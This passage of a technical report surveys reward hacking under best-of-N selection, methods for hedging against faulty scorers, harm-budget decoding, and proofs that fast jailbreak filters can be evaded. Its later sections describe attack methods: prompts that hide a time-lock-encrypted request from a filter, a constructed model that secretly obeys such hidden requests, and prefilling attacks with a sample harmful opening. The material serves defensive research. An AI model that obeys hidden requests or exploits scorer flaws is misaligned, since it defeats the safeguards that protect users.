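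According to their theorem, V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too broad, because a true reward that rises, falls and rises again across the percentiles can produce a best-of-N curve that does the same. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version, in which V(N) never has more turning points than r(u). If r(u) has a single peak, developers can therefore stop at the first N where another sample no longer helps. If r(u) never falls, more samples never reduce the average true reward, however inaccurate the scores are in other ways.

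### How far selection can move a policy

The KL bound from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is about 3.6 for 100 samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same formula to convert a divergence of 5 into 405 samples. Its test on small Gemma models compared three reward models. The standard one gave the answers it selected higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human preferences, scored the standard model's selections lowest.

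A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if the scorer's error always lies within a range of width M, selection can increase the average error by at most M√(KL/2). With the best-of-N bound on KL, this limit exceeds M once there are 20 or more samples. It then adds no information, because the average error can never change by more than M anyway.

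A simpler limit is more useful for rare faults. Best-of-N returns one of its N draws, so it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was under the policy. With 100 samples, an overrated answer that the policy gives once in a million draws will reach the user at most 0.01% of the time. Training that makes unsafe answers rare enough therefore also protects against mistakes in the scorer, unless an attacker finds a prompt that makes those answers common again.

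### Hedging against the scorer

Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, which means selecting less strongly than you would if you relied on the scores alone. One way is to lower N. Another is soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Here λ sets the strength of selection, not the penalty for harm. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

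The researchers' own method, Best-of-Poisson, has one setting to tune, while soft best-of-N has two. For each request, the program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. When the scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the result is very close to the tilted distribution that RLHF aims for. At the same average score, its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 higher than that distribution's. Developers could use Best-of-Poisson to try different strengths of training without fine-tuning a model for each. It still over-optimises a faulty scorer if μ is too high.

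HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, chooses the strength. It needs a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles, estimates how the average true reward changes with N, λ or μ, and finds the setting where that change is zero. In the example with r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, it would choose N = 10. For soft best-of-N, it finds the λ where the selected answers' true rewards and percentiles have zero covariance.

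To test hedging, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with a small Pythia model and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring answers. When the reversal affected the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples upwards. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, in some cases with 25% of the labels wrong, and used the larger one as the true reward on 800 prompts. Hedging again avoided the decline in true reward. When the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection at all.

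HedgeTune's need for true rewards is a serious limitation in safety work. Khalaf and colleagues suggest substituting a stronger but more expensive judge, and their own experiment used a learned model in that role. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the scorer, its scores would not show the decline in true reward, and HedgeTune would set the selection strength too high.

### How often real scorers fail at the top

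Gui and colleagues tested how common the decline is, using public data on 13 learned reward models and five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Each prompt had 32 answers that a program could mark right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as answers overall. The six exceptions were all in programming.

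Some of those failures were large. With InternLM2-7B as the scorer, best-of-32 was 17 percentage points less accurate than a single random answer, and with the much larger Nemotron-340B it was 8 points less accurate. Eurus-RM-7B raised accuracy slightly at two samples and then lost 6 points by 32 samples.

The researchers' analysis also shows that whether results decline depends on the kind of scoring error. If each score is the true reward plus an independent error from a normal distribution, more samples keep improving the result. If very large errors are relatively common, the selected answers eventually become no better than random ones. If the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than random choice. Adversarial prompts could make errors larger for bad answers, because harmful answers to these prompts may be unlike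 anything in the scorer's training data.

The proposed safeguard is to check the highest-scoring answers against known outcomes and cap N, the number of samples, if those answers are worse than average. On data not used to choose the cap, this raised accuracy over best-of-32 by 9 percentage points in the six failing combinations, but by less than 1 point across all 65. An ordinary measure of how often the scorer ranks a right answer above a wrong one predicted the failures about as well as this check did.

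These results make reward hacking look less common than the theory might suggest, but they cover only up to 32 samples and questions with checkable answers. Gui and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed pool of answers can rule out a decline with more samples. For example, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the number of samples approaches 1,000.

### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

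Another remedy changes the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, start from the idea that a reward model is reliable on typical answers and unreliable on unusual ones. Their method, caution, subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity:

adjusted score = reward − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the reward model's internal representation of prompt *x* and answer *y*, taken from one of its middle layers. P is a small network trained to predict that representation from the policy's own answers to ordinary prompts. P's prediction error is subtracted from the score as a penalty, which is small for familiar answers and larger for unusual ones. Training P requires prompts but no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much computation as computing the reward.

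The name "caution" reverses "curiosity", which gives a reinforcement-learning agent extra reward for reaching states it predicts badly. Caution is a form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate when there is little evidence.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, with P trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning tasks from other fields. The table gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at 512:

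| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on every benchmark. On the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model entirely worked best, which suggests that using its scores there made the results worse.

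A network trained to predict random features was much less effective than one trained to predict the reward model's features. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but made selection worse, because they also predicted unusual answers well and so no longer flagged them.

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier pessimistic methods are too conservative. They mainly criticise a 2025 method by Audrey Huang, Block and others, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base policy. Yu and colleagues say it penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones, and rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Caution instead scores each answer separately, so a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty. However, it can distinguish unusual good answers from unusual bad ones only through the reward model's own features.

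The researchers expect caution to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. Part of caution's benefit there came from favouring answers in the required format. In one example, a long, wrong answer that ignored the format ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th once the penalty was applied. Familiarity is a weaker guide to safety. If an overrated unsafe answer is rare and looks unusual, caution should help. If an attack makes 90% of the policy's answers unsafe, the unsafe answers may count as familiar and a refusal as unusual, depending on the answers used to train P. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiment, the confidence rule that had helped in mathematics raised the attack success rate, so caution's gains on reasoning tasks may not carry over to safety either.

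### Answers accepted only after many attempts

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has no top score to exploit, but it makes mistakes too. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that its accepted answers were less reliable when the first ones came late. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem and used a verifier that compared only the final answer with the known one. Mathematicians with PhDs then checked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems:

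| When the verifier first accepted a solution | Accepted solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Within 2 attempts | 28% |
| On attempt 3 or 4 | 35% |
| On attempts 5 to 8 | 49% |

Many of the errors were presumably cases where flawed reasoning reached the right number by luck. Two language-model judges found the same trend but far fewer errors, at most 24% in the last group.

A run of rejections is evidence that the policy rarely solves the problem, and accepted answers are more often bad when the policy gives fewer good ones, as in the earlier retry example. An answer accepted late is therefore more likely to be bad than one accepted early, even though on any given problem the eighth draw is no more likely to be a false positive than the first.

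*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses this dependence through Youden's index, the share of good answers a verifier accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. Resampling until the verifier accepts an answer removes a fraction of the bad answers equal to this index times the share of the policy's answers that are good, divided by the overall acceptance rate. With an index of 0.85, the verifier in the retry example removes 94% of the unsafe answers from the policy that is unsafe 10% of the time, but only 63% from the one that is unsafe 90% of the time.

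The percentages in the table apply to mathematics and to a verifier that ignores the reasoning, so they do not predict the error rate of a safety classifier that reads the whole answer. The statistical argument still applies, because if the verifier has already rejected several answers to a request, the policy probably tends to answer that request unsafely, and the next accepted answer deserves less trust. This is a reason to fail closed after a few attempts rather than keep sampling.

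### Training against the same scorer

Fine-tuning has the same problem, because it aims for the tilted distribution, which also favors answers the scorer overrates. In the earlier example, the policy gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time. If the scorer rates that answer 5β higher than all the others, where β is the strength of the KL penalty, tilting multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. The ideal fine-tuned policy then gives it 60% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which fine-tuning moves probability onto a poor answer that starts at 2%, even though the reward is a useful guide to quality on the original policy's answers.

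Experiments agree with the theory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a better reward model, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and selection at test time. It reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before.

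Neither best-of-N nor fine-tuning is always safer. Wahi calculated the effect of both on a made-up task with five possible answers and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. With a scorer that overrated two rare answers, an idealised version of fine-tuning raised the true reward to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting tried. Best-of-N raised it to 0.68, but it then fell towards 0.10 as N grew. With a scorer that overrated a common bad answer, both methods lowered the true reward from the start.

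Selection can also put the scorer's mistakes into training data. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions that the verifier had accepted, after replacing 20% of the answer labels with a false answer of 0. With 16 attempts per problem, the search found solutions matching the false label for 28.1% of samples, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. The model trained with two attempts was still less accurate, at 12.7% versus 19.1%, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of useful examples. Their own method makes two attempts and, if both fail, shows the model the labelled answer and has it correct one of them. This method matched the false label for 4.9% of samples and reached 20.4% accuracy.

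As with LARA's λ, a scoring error is easier to correct in selection than in a trained policy. Training is also not subject to the best-of-N limit on how much more likely an answer can become, so it may make an unsafe answer common in single samples even if that answer was once too rare for any practical search to find.

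## Tracking a harm budget during decoding, and the limits of filters

InferenceGuard (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*) checks for harm while the model is still writing, unlike best-of-N, which scores only finished answers. It gives every answer a fixed harm budget and steers the model away from continuations that would exceed it. The limit applies to each answer, whereas Safe RLHF and LARA limit only the average harm across answers.

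Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this search keeps every answer within the budget. Another group has proved that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can catch all the harmful prompts. The two results are compatible because the guarantee for InferenceGuard assumes a correct measure of harm, which an outside program cannot always compute.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

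InferenceGuard treats writing as a CMDP. Besides the text so far, its state includes the remaining harm budget *z*. The budget starts at the limit *d*, and the program updates it after every step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Here *c* is the safety cost of the step and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.999 in the experiments. Later harm counts for slightly less in the total, so dividing by γ lets the remaining budget cover slightly more of it. With this rule, *z* stays above zero exactly as long as the discounted total cost is below *d*.

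The planner also changes what it minimises. While some budget remains, it counts the ordinary task cost, which is low for helpful answers. Once the budget is gone, it counts a prohibitive cost *n* instead. Suppose an answer has a budget of 1, there is no discounting, and its first three steps have safety costs of 0, 0.4 and 0.7:

| Step | Safety cost | Budget left | What the planner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
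| Start | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | task cost |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | task cost |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | *n* |

A sentence with a harm score of 0.7 would have fitted the budget at the start, and it is too high at the third step only because the second step used 0.4. A fixed penalty λ can't make this distinction, since the penalty is 0.7λ in either case. If the model could continue with a sentence that scores 0.2, 0.4 of the budget would remain, and the planner would choose that sentence even if it were much less useful.

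### Searching in blocks of text

InferenceGuard uses beam search to approximate the best policy for this problem, because finding it exactly would mean considering every possible answer. In the main experiments, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, scores them, keeps the best quarter and extends those by another 32 tokens. It repeats this until the answers are finished or reach 128 tokens.

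Ji and colleagues trained a critic to judge unfinished answers. It has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the language models in the tests. Its inputs are the hidden states and stored attention data that the language model already computes as it generates text. One output of the critic predicts whether any budget will remain when the answer is finished, and the other predicts the final task cost. The researchers sampled five answers to each prompt from the unmodified model, scored the finished answers, and trained the critic to predict those results. Unlike the safety critic in C-MCTS, which learns partly from its own predictions, this one learns only from finished answers. Because it predicts safety and task cost separately, developers can change *n* without retraining it.

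The search scores each candidate by one of four rules:

- A finished answer with budget left gets its task cost.
- A finished answer that has used up its budget gets *n*.
- An unfinished answer gets its predicted task cost if the critic puts the chance of finishing within the budget above 50%.
- Any other unfinished answer gets *n*.

If every candidate gets *n*, InferenceGuard samples again and makes the tokens from the failed candidates much less likely at the same positions, which pushes the model towards different wording. The experiments allowed two rounds of sampling per block. After the last round, InferenceGuard continues with the best candidates it has, even if all of them got *n*.

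### What the safety theorem assumes

"Almost surely" means "with probability one". The theorem states that, when *n* is infinite, the best policy almost surely keeps its answers within the budget if its average cost is finite. If the policy had any chance of exceeding the budget, the infinite cost of doing so would make its average cost infinite. By a companion theorem, the planner can work with the model's internal states instead of the text. The best policy that uses only those states is also the best for the original problem among policies of that kind.

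The guarantee depends on three conditions:

1. The cost function is correct and never negative. Ji and colleagues prove safety only relative to a given cost model, so if that model assigns no cost to a harmful answer, the theorem counts the answer as safe. A negative safety cost would refill the budget and let harmless sentences pay for a harmful one, the same kind of offsetting that can hide severe harm behind a safe average. The experiments used a cost model from Dai and colleagues that gives safe text negative scores, so they meet this condition only if the program counts those scores as zero.
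2. Every prompt has some answer within the budget. A refusal would usually qualify, but the search can only use one if the model writes it.
3. The planner has solved the decision problem. A beam search over 128 samples, guided by a learned critic, may miss a safe answer that exists.

An infinite penalty is needed mainly for the proof. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, so a planner that could evaluate every continuation would need only a finite penalty *n* larger than any possible reduction in task cost. In practice, the hard part is finding a safe continuation, and a larger penalty doesn't help with that.

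### Safety rates on Alpaca and Beaver

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with 3,400 test prompts, with a harm budget of 10 per answer. The two policies were Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which came from three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca. They also adapted earlier search methods, either by adding a fixed penalty for harm (λ = 5) or by tracking the budget. In the table, "safe" means within the budget, and times are in seconds per answer.

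| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: time | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 58 | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search with 128 samples, fixed penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
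| Beam search with 128 samples, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.4% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS, guided by cost alone | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

With the critic, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on Alpaca and 100% on Beaver. Tracking the budget gave more safe answers and higher rewards than a fixed penalty in every matched comparison. A low average cost did not guarantee a high safety rate. On Alpaca, best-of-500 with a fixed penalty had an average cost of −1.27, lower than InferenceGuard's −1.01, but only 52% of its answers stayed within the budget.

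A method can also easily reach a high safety rate by giving useless answers. ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, gave safe answers to 98.4% of Beaver prompts, but its reward was close to zero. Most of its answers were very short, and many of the published examples are barely grammatical.

The theorem does not apply to the 9% of Alpaca's answers that exceeded the budget, because the search had not solved the decision problem. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and measure the results, so these failures do not come from a disagreement between two measures of harm. The shared cost model also means that the 100% on Beaver shows that the search could satisfy that model, but not that people would judge every answer safe. Even by this measure, 3,400 prompts without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

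The cost model's scores also differ from people's judgments. Without search, it scored 24% of Beaver's answers as over the budget, while Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged 2.45% of answers harmful after the same training. The prompts were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a budget of 10 is a strict standard.

Alpaca's average hides large differences between prompts, as with the mathematics problems in Iyengar's study. Best-of-200 with a budget gave a safe answer on only 60% of prompts. Assuming that the search chose a safe answer whenever there was one, Alpaca produced none in 200 attempts on the other 40%, and none in 500 attempts on 34%. For Beaver, only about 2% of prompts had no safe answer among 200 samples. Safety training had made safe answers common enough for the search to find, even on prompts where a single answer would often exceed the budget.

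The retries partly make up for a weak policy by forcing the model away from its usual wording. On Alpaca, plain beam search with a budget reached 58.9%, while InferenceGuard without the critic reached 88.1% with the same number of samples. Ji and colleagues explain that ordinary beam search cannot learn from previous mistakes. The retries probably also account for most of the extra time, since InferenceGuard without the critic took 26 seconds longer than beam search on Alpaca but was no slower on Beaver. Even on Beaver, it took about 33 times as long as a single answer.

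None of these tests used jailbreaks, and Ji and colleagues leave open for future work whether their guarantee extends to such attacks. In *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, Tan, Dong and colleagues apply a related idea to jailbreaks by adding up risk over the whole answer. They note that earlier defences often reject harmless content.

### Why a fast filter can miss a harmful prompt

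Companies often try to stop jailbreaks with a filter, a separate program that checks prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. In this report's terms, a filter is a verifier. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied whether such filters can always work. They assumed that the filter's designers can test the model on any prompts they like but the filter cannot see the model's weights. They also required the filter to accept ordinary prompts, because otherwise it could reject everything.

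Their main result depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which more processors cannot speed up. The best-known version starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* at each step. The puzzle's maker chooses *n* as the product of two secret primes and can use them to compute the result faster.

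For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can calculate (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get the same answer directly from 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes too large to find by trial.

The proof constructs an attacker and a matching model. A program that writes ordinary prompts chooses randomly between words. Ball and colleagues design a way of making these choices that lets a reader recover the random bits from the finished text. Their attacker replaces the random bits with a request locked inside a puzzle. The puzzle is assumed to be secure, meaning that a program without time to solve it can't tell the locked request from random bits. A filter too fast to solve the puzzle therefore can't tell the attacker's prompt from an ordinary one,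 but the model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

This attack requires no secret agreement between the attacker and the model, so any user could carry it out. In two variants of the theorem, the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, and no polynomial-time filter can detect the prompts, even one more powerful than the model.

### What the filtering theorem covers

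For any language model, Ball and colleagues can construct another that almost always behaves identically on ordinary prompts but also obeys hidden requests, so tests with ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to distinguish the two. This is a worst-case result and does not show that existing models obey requests hidden in this way. The researchers acknowledge that the constructed model may seem contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system, which is broader than the theorem.

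There is some evidence that the weakness matters in practice. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reports small experiments in which many known jailbreaks passed two public filters. The number that passed usually rose when reading the request took extra computation.

The theorem also applies only to filters much faster than the model, those that take far fewer than tᵉ steps, where *t* is the number of squarings and *e* is some number between 0 and 1. If *e* were one half and *t* were a trillion, it would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. Ball and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. That goes beyond the proof, which does not cover a filter with half the model's computation. The steps also have to happen one after another,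 so running a small filter on more processors would not help.

The theorem also assumes that ordinary prompts are varied enough to hide a message. It does not apply to a system that accepts only a short list of fixed commands, because an attacker then has very little room to hide one.

The cryptographic assumptions are unproven. No one has proved that repeated squaring cannot be sped up, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break this type of puzzle. Other puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues did not settle whether their proof works with every type. The public-key variant also needs secure public-key encryption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes the fundamental security of such encryption as an open mathematical problem.

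### Filters that check or rewrite

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it sees the answer as well as the prompt. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise in the answer, a filter is easy to build. Their theorem covers harm that shows only when someone acts on the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

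For this case they construct a model whose answers look like those of a harmless one, and a measure of harm that depends on a hidden message. The message is locked in a puzzle that takes far more time to solve than the filter has. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. The filter is at a disadvantage because it has less time than the world in which the answer has its effects. The theorem shows that such a measure of harm can exist, but not that harms of this kind are common.

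A filter could also rewrite each prompt to try to destroy any hidden request. Ball and colleagues link this to watermarking, in which a developer hides a detectable pattern in a model's text. If a watermark survives a type of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to hide a request that survives it too. Their result covers only edits that leave the watermark detectable, so a filter that rewrites prompts more thoroughly might still work.

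### What the two results leave possible

InferenceGuard can avoid part of the problem with prompt filters because its scorers also evaluate the answer. If a model follows a hidden request and writes plainly dangerous instructions, a correct cost function would detect them, and a search that had solved the decision problem would avoid them. This guarantee is unavailable only for harm that no cost function can detect in the time it has. InferenceGuard's theorem still holds for such harm, but it has no practical use because nobody can supply the correct cost function it requires.

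*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* concludes that filtering needs access to the model's internals and comparable computing power. The proofs show that some filters fail without these, but not that a filter with both would succeed. In the constructed model, the hidden request must appear somewhere in the computation once the model has solved the puzzle, so a program reading the internal states might detect the request without solving the puzzle. InferenceGuard's critic has access to the internal states, but it learns to predict how the cost model will score finished text. If the cost model misses a type of harm, the critic's training does not teach it to detect that harm, even if the internal states contain the evidence.

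The 2025 paper also applies the theorem to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI". This system would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check the actions of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues object that if a trustworthy system is that capable, there is little reason to use the untrusted one. One possible answer is that the Scientist AI is designed not to act, so a company that wanted an agent would still need a separate system.

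Harm is hard to define as well as to compute. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which attempts to verify filters mathematically, notes that "harmful behavior" has no natural definition in terms of possible inputs. Its method therefore analyses a region of the filter's internal representations, and it found weaknesses in filters that had seemed promising in tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that computational limits make a general procedure for verifying whole models in open-ended use unlikely, but that developers may still be able to verify restricted systems or particular properties.

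Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested whether more filtering can reduce harm to zero. They placed several types of filter around current language models and gradually increased the number of queries the filters could make on adversarial prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit because they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining answers counted as harmful may have been harmless ones that contained a listed word. Their "white-box-inspired" filter relied on answer length and signs of confidence rather than internal states, so the experiment does not test a critic like InferenceGuard's.

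Dutt and colleagues also argue that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. The tilted distribution behind Safe RLHF has this property. A search that fails closed can make an answer's probability exactly zero if its scorer always recognises the answer as harmful.

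## The compute cost of searching for safe answers

InferenceGuard took more than 30 times as long as generating a single unguarded answer. Scoring the candidates can account for much of the computation in such a search, even when the scorer is much smaller than the policy. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly attack success falls as a search uses more computation. Beam search and MCTS, which do well in mathematics, did worse than best-of-N with the same amount of computation. The researchers then designed a scorer that greatly reduces the computation beam search needs.

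### Why best-of-N beat beam search and MCTS

Best-of-N needs only an outcome reward model, which scores finished answers. Beam search and MCTS have to compare unfinished answers, so they use a process reward model, which scores each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that an outcome model gives only one coarse signal for a long chain of reasoning. In a safety search, a step can be as small as one token.

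Qiu and colleagues tested the methods against a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. For a question about distributing pirated films, the answer might begin "Step 1: Prepare the content:". A model that has learned to open with a refusal can't do so, because the attacker has already written the opening. Earlier researchers had reported a 100% success rate with this attack against Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5.

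The policy was Llama 3 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, and the process reward model was Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier about an eighth of the size. The attacker supplied ten tokens, and the policy generated up to 32 more. The researchers measured computation in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations). At about 90 TFLOP, the attack success rate was around 0.5 with best-of-N, 0.7 with beam search and 0.8 with MCTS. This first test appears to have used only 32 prompts (the published rates are multiples of 1/32), but the methods ranked in the same order in a larger test.

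Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of scorer calls. Best-of-N calls the scorer once for each finished answer, while a tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. When they increased the number of continuations per partial answer in beam search from two to four, the attack success rate fell from 0.781 to 0.562, but the computation rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Best-of-N had achieved a slightly lower attack success rate with 90 TFLOP.

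They also conclude that wider exploration makes these searches less efficient, but this depends on the computation ceiling they chose. They measure efficiency as ln(L/C) divided by the attack success rate, where C is the computation used and L is the ceiling. With their ceiling of 500 TFLOP, beam search scores 1.80 with two continuations and 0.80 with four. With a ceiling of 5,000 TFLOP, the scores would be 4.75 and 4.89, so the wider search would score higher. The comparison with best-of-N does not depend on the ceiling.

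The scorer's accuracy may matter too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which tree search needed a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to beat simpler ranking methods. Qiu and colleagues write that safety questions rarely have a single right answer, so a search can't check its candidates by majority vote, as it often can in mathematics.

### Rating every next token in one call

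SAFFRON-1 is a scorer that takes a partial answer and returns a score for every token that could come next. The search therefore needs one call per partial answer instead of one per candidate token. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a scorer of this kind for general alignment. On a summarisation dataset, that scorer cut the average time per answer from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

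SAFFRON-1's beam search first limits the candidates to the policy's most probable tokens, enough to cover 80% of the probability. The scorer rates those tokens, and the search keeps the highest-rated continuations across the whole beam.

Suppose a search keeps two partial answers, considers five next tokens for each, and writes 32 tokens. At the first step there is only the prompt to continue, so an ordinary process reward model needs 5 calls. Each of the other 31 steps needs 2 × 5 = 10 calls, for a total of 315. The new scorer needs 1 call at the first step and 2 at each later step, for a total of 63.

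Calls also differ in cost, because a scorer that has to read 30 tokens does more work than one that reads a single token. A language model can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens and process only the new ones, which is called key–value caching. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) used this technique to make token-by-token scoring affordable. The table counts the answer tokens that the scorer has to process in the example, leaving out the prompt:

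| Method | Scorer calls | Tokens processed without caching | Tokens processed with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| Beam search, one call per candidate | 315 | 5,275 | 315 |
| Beam search, one call per partial answer | 63 | 992 | 62 |

With both changes, the scorer does about as much work in this beam search as in best-of-2, but the search can compare candidates at every token. Partial answers in a beam often begin with the same words, so Qiu and colleagues store cached results in a tree that holds each shared beginning once. If one candidate begins "I cannot help" and another "I cannot explain", the program processes "I cannot" only once.

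To train the scorer, the researchers ran Llama Guard on a public set of conversations and recorded its score after each token, which gave 4 million scores. Running it on every plausible next token at every position would have taken a lot of compute. If a conversation contains "mix the flour", the beginning "mix the" has a label only for "flour". Training reduces the squared error on that token's predicted score and ignores the predictions for other tokens, which get labels from other conversations. Most of the trained scorer's predictions are within 1 point of Llama Guard's scores, which range from −10 to 10.

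The new scorer imitates Llama Guard, so it is unlikely to judge partial answers better than Llama Guard does. Its advantage over ordinary beam search therefore supports the explanation that the compute used by scorer calls was limiting the performance of tree search.

Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appear in the training conversations. Training never corrects the scorer's predictions for them, so these could take any value. The search excludes such tokens by giving them a score of minus infinity. This rule fails closed, unlike the one in C-MCTS, but it also prevents the search from using those tokens in harmless answers. The rule considers tokens one at a time, so it does not catch unfamiliar combinations of familiar tokens, for which the scores may be just as unreliable.

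### How safety improves with more search

Qiu and colleagues then gave each method about as much computation as best-of-32 and tested them on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.897 | 0.660 |
| MCTS | 0.794 | 0.435 |
| Beam search | 0.758 | 0.415 |
| Best-of-N | 0.582 | 0.285 |
| SAFFRON-1 | 0.409 | 0.175 |

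A wider beam lowers the rate further. On Harmful HEx-PHI, the results by number of partial answers kept were:

| Width | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.827 | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.558 | 0.497 | 0.382 | 0.336 |

Doubling the width lowers the attack success rate by about 8 percentage points on average, so steady gains in safety require exponentially more computation. The last doubling lowered the rate by less than 5 points, and a third of the attacks still succeeded at width 64.

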